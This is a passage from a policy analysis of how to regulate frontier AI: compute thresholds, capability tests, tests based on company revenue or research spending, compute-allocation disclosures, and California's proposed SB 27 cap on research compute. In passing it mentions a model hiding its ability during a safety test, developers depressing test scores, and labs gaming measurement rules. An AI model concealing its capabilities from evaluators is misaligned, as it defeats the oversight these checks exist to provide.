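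Capability also matters when a developer tries to rebut the presumption that applies above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Low test scores would be natural evidence, but a developer can easily produce them by giving the model little time, few tools or poor instructions. The Commission should therefore ask how hard the developer tried to get a high score. The Act also lets the Commission run its own evaluations in some circumstances and request access to the model to do so.

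No law seems to use an index score as a trigger. The closest proposal is from Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose expert panel could use test scores to decide when to lower the compute threshold. This is safer than using a score to decide one company's duties, because the panel can look at several models and correct a mistake at its next review.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a US federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should test the most advanced models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the agency could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. There are no agreed methods for testing several of the risks the proposal lists, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse the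 release of a model that failed, so errors in the test would have much more serious consequences.

### Compute, tests or both

An invented example shows how the errors of a compute threshold and a test combine. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 100 of them have a dangerous ability. The threshold covers 300 models, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models it is used on and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

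| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 80 | 220 | 20 |
| Test alone | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Compute first, then the test | 300 | 72 | 22 | 28 |
| The same, plus 50 smaller models that experts pick out | 350 | 81 | 26 | 19 |

Compute alone gives by far the most false alarms, because it covers every large model, however harmless, so it suits only light duties.

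Testing all 1,000 models catches the largest number of harmful ones, but one team working at METR's pace of one to two weeks per model would need about 20 to 40 years. Most of those models would come from small developers with no other reason to deal with a regulator. The 10% error rate also produces as many false alarms as correct ones, because harmless models are much more common.

Applying the compute threshold first and then the test cuts the false alarms by 90%, but it misses more dangerous models than either method alone, because a model escapes if it is below the threshold or if the test fails to reveal the ability. In this example, the threshold misses 20 dangerous models and the test misses 8, so the regulator would gain more from finding suspicious small models than from slightly improving the test.

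The last row shows the result if experts also choose 50 smaller models to test and 10 of them are dangerous. With only 50 more tests, the number of dangerous models caught rises from 72 to 81. The EU's scientific panel could choose the models, but it would need leads, such as surprising benchmark results, incident reports or signs of distillation from a much larger model.

A combined rule could also keep some duties in place even when a model does well on safety tests. A regulator could require security, record-keeping, incident reporting and testing from every developer above the compute threshold, and use the test results only to decide on extra safeguards or limits on release. If a model hid its ability during the test, the extra safeguards would not apply, but its developer would still have to protect the weights and report incidents.

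## Measuring the company instead of the model

Protecting weights, keeping records and reporting incidents are jobs for a company, so a law can also decide whom to cover by a company's revenue, its spending on AI research or the total computing power it controls. Accountants already audit revenue and spending, and a company usually outlasts its models by years.

### The argument for covering companies

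Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that models change too much for the law to attach duties to them. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and wrap them in software, so a law that requires a report on every "new model" has to define how big a change makes a model new. Under a rule that applied to companies, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found. It would also report any decision between those reports that was likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

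Some dangers also depend on more than any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It might also have a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model with that information, which could be more dangerous together than apart.

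Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug riskier, so drug law regulates one product at a time. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, which is why much of financial law regulates the bank. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is now considering another idea from finance, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers.

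Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP strengthens the argument for measuring the company, because a test of the company doesn't depend on how much compute each model used. A test based on the company's total compute has the same advantage. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, whether the company trains one model or fifty. But a cloud company that only rents out chips may have far more of them, so the law would also have to require evidence that the company develops AI.

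A company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be easy to notice.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies too small for the test to cover. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for smaller companies. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, companies outside the test could have dangerous abilities within a few years.

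Measuring a company's spending also has some of the same problems as measuring its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counts spending on research that aims to produce models with broad, human-like reasoning, so an official would have to decide whether a project had that aim before counting its cost.

### Revenue or research spending

Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) quotes SB 53's $500 million revenue test, which counts the gross revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year. According to the California State Assembly analysis, a revenue test was originally meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It does this well because revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but revenue is a much weaker guide to what the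 company is building.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Anthropic would accept either a spending test or a revenue test, but for the revenue test it would count only revenue from AI and adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation.

The table applies the tests to invented companies. It leaves out the compute thresholds that SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal also apply.

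| Company | All revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | AI revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab with $20 billion in AI revenue and $10 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded lab with no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer with $150 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending | Missed | Missed | Missed |
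| The same foreign developer, owned by a retailer with $50 billion in revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed |

The revenue tests don't cover the lab that has investors but no customers, although it may be training models as powerful as the large lab's. The research test does, and because it includes the words "plans to", it can cover the lab in its first year of heavy spending. Under SB 53's slower test, a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not enter the stricter tier until 2028.

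Both tests can miss the open-weight developer. Other companies can run its models without paying it, so its revenue doesn't reflect how widely people use them. Its research may also cost less because salaries are lower or because it learns from other companies' models. Lowering the research threshold to $500 million would catch this developer, but also more domestic start-ups. And a regulator in California may struggle to obtain reliable accounts from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

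The last row shows that who owns a developer can matter more than anything the developer does. SB 53 would count the retailer's sales of shoes and furniture, while a test based on AI revenue would exclude them.

### Affiliates and shared costs

Counting affiliates works better when one company controls another than when the two are partners. For example, a cloud company that owns 30% of an AI lab, supplies its chips and shares its research could build a model with the lab without either controlling the other. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. This would cover more joint projects than a test of control, but would still not cover informal cooperation.

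Companies routinely report total revenue in their accounts, but they usually don't report AI revenue separately. If 10 million people pay $30 a month for office software with an AI assistant, the company earns $3.6 billion a year. If it attributes 10% of the price to the assistant, its AI revenue is $360 million; at 20%, it is $720 million. Either share might be defensible, but only the second puts the company above the threshold.

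Research spending is similarly hard to measure because definitions differ on which costs to include. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing for AI research, $500 million on researchers' pay and $200 million on training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan's broad definition would probably include all $1.3 billion. Casper and colleagues leave out human labour, which gives $800 million. California's new bill, SB 27, counts computing and pay, which gives $1.1 billion. A law that sets a $1 billion threshold therefore needs to list the costs that count towards it.

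Published costs can be misleadingly low. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, which V3 partly learned from. They recommend itemised reports that auditors can check, and separate thresholds for cost and compute. Staying under both thresholds is harder than staying under one, because a developer that pays people to write its data spends a lot of money but uses little compute, while one that generates the data with a model does the opposite.

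### The share of compute spent on improving AI

None of these totals shows how a company uses its resources. Of two labs with the same revenue and chips, one might mostly serve customers while the other mostly trains new models. In 2026 this difference became important to people who want to "pace" AI, meaning to control how fast it advances without stopping it. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean or how to do it.

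A day earlier, Dean and Larsen (2026) had published one of the most concrete proposals so far, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under it, companies would regularly disclose, in four steps, how they divide their computing power between improving AI and everything else.

1. **Log every job.** The company records how many chip-hours each job used, the type of chip, when it ran and who started it. For research, it also records the code and data. For work done by a model, it records which model ran and how many tokens it processed, and keeps the transcript unless the user has an agreement that data will not be stored. The log also links related jobs, so that an auditor can see, for example, that an AI agent started a training experiment.
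2. **Convert and classify.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company separately estimates how much of its computing power was idle.
3. **Publish the result.** A report, perhaps every two weeks, gives the share for each category, the conversion rates between chips, the method and the likely error. It also describes about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.
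4. **Audit it.** A third party checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two jobs: confirming that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company says, and confirming that there are no others. The second job needs the kind of evidence that chip registers and electricity records provide.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. A blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also describes how the same company might look after shifting most of its research compute to other work.

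| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The sum of the first two rows, which is the measure of interest, falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their estimate depends on forecasts about automated research that nobody can yet check.

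How a company converts between types of chip can greatly change research's measured share of its computing. Suppose it has 60,000 old chips serving customers and 40,000 new ones doing research. Counted in chip-hours, research takes 40%. If each new chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an old one, the share is 62.5%. The company could instead compare how fast the chips read their memory, which often limits how quickly a model can answer. If the new ones are 1.5 times as fast, the share is 50%. A regulator should therefore set one conversion table for all companies to use.

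Dean and Larsen consider their own basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then, though this is a design estimate rather than the result of an audit. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a lab that reports using 15% of its compute for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than it declared. If it is a share of the research figure, the true number would be at most about 16%.

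Even the larger error would be tolerable in a public disclosure, since it could hardly hide the difference between a lab at 20% and one at 66%. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to a channel with real penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

### SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It would require monthly reports on how developers allocate their computing power and set a legal limit on the share used for research.

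*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account and supports the bill. Its writers have advised one of the bill's sponsors, and their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also published Larsen and Dean's post. According to their analysis, the limit would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects the limit to cover the five fastest-moving labs.

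From April 1, 2027, these developers could use no more than a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. It would also make developers wait for an unspecified period before using a new model to automate their own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long term. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, and from July 2027 it could also set a minimum share for safety.

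Capping the share of its chips that a lab can use for research doesn't cap the number it can use. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of one million H100s and uses 660,000 of them for research. A 20% cap would force it to cut that to 200,000. But if the lab grew to 3.3 million chips and used the rest to serve customers, it could legally return to 660,000. A well-funded lab without revenue would be much worse off, because it has no customers to use the other 80%. It might have to rent out most of its chips, possibly to competitors.

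Among other weaknesses, Lifland and colleagues note that the bill does not require independent verification of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and gives the regulator no power to audit before then. Newsweek describes the reports as subject to independent verification, but for those 18 months the state would be enforcing the cap using numbers that companies supplied themselves.

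The bill also counts operations instead of chip-hours, and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a lab divides identical chips equally between research at 40% utilisation and customer service at 10%. Research takes 80% of the total if the lab counts the operations the chips actually perform, but only 50% if it counts what they could perform at full speed. A lab close to the cap would choose the second method.

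The definition of covered spending creates another gap. As Lifland and colleagues read it, only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might escape coverage by doing more of its research with smaller models. A covered lab could also leave some of the research to start-ups that use its models as ordinary customers. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, still blank in the bill, but they will deter little if nobody can prove a violation.

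Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports it too. He also reports that the AI commentator known as Roon is worried about using a fractional cap on compute but likes other parts of the bill.

### Telling research from service and safety work

A cap also depends on whether an auditor can tell what a job is for, which is easy for some jobs but not for others.

| Job | Category |
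|---|---|
| Training a larger model | Research |
| Answering a customer's question about cooking | Service |
| Answering a customer whose conversation later becomes training data | Service, then research |
| Helping a start-up design a better training method | Service in the log, research in effect |
| Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Safety, unless the results also guide training |
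| Building a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning | Both |

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit they cannot give a crisp definition, but think the exact line matters little as long as the work outside it cannot improve capabilities much. Casper and colleagues similarly exempt only activities that reduce risks to society without making the model more capable, and they would require a justification that auditors can check.

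The broad definition makes it harder to disguise research as safety work, but it also counts some useful safety work toward the cap, which leaves less room for training. Suppose 15% of a lab's compute is clearly for research and another 12% is for projects that might improve both safety and capabilities. Its research share is between 15% and 27%, so under a 20% cap, whether the lab is breaking the law depends on how those projects are classified.

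Publishing 30 random projects would help expose large errors. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really belonged to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If it were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an August proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests requiring labs to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. An auditor could then check that the work was published instead of judging its purpose, and a lab would have little reason to put valuable capabilities research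 in the safety share, where competitors could read it. The auditor would still have to distinguish real customers from a lab's own research partners.

The effect of requiring a minimum share of compute for safety also depends on where the extra compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, new capabilities arrive later if the lab takes the extra compute from capabilities research, but on the same dates as before if it takes it from customers. A minimum safety share on its own may therefore not slow AI at all.

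In the version of the model where a catastrophe has a 75% chance at full speed, taking compute from customers and doing the safety work early cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one percentage point more. The result depends on assumed figures for how quickly safety research produces results and how much customers can give up, so it is not a forecast, but it is a reason to doubt that a cap on research must be the main tool. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well the safety research will work makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

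IFP, a US think tank, would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only after they cross a threshold. This would spare companies a permanent cap, but a regulator would have to measure both how far AI has automated research and how each company uses its chips.
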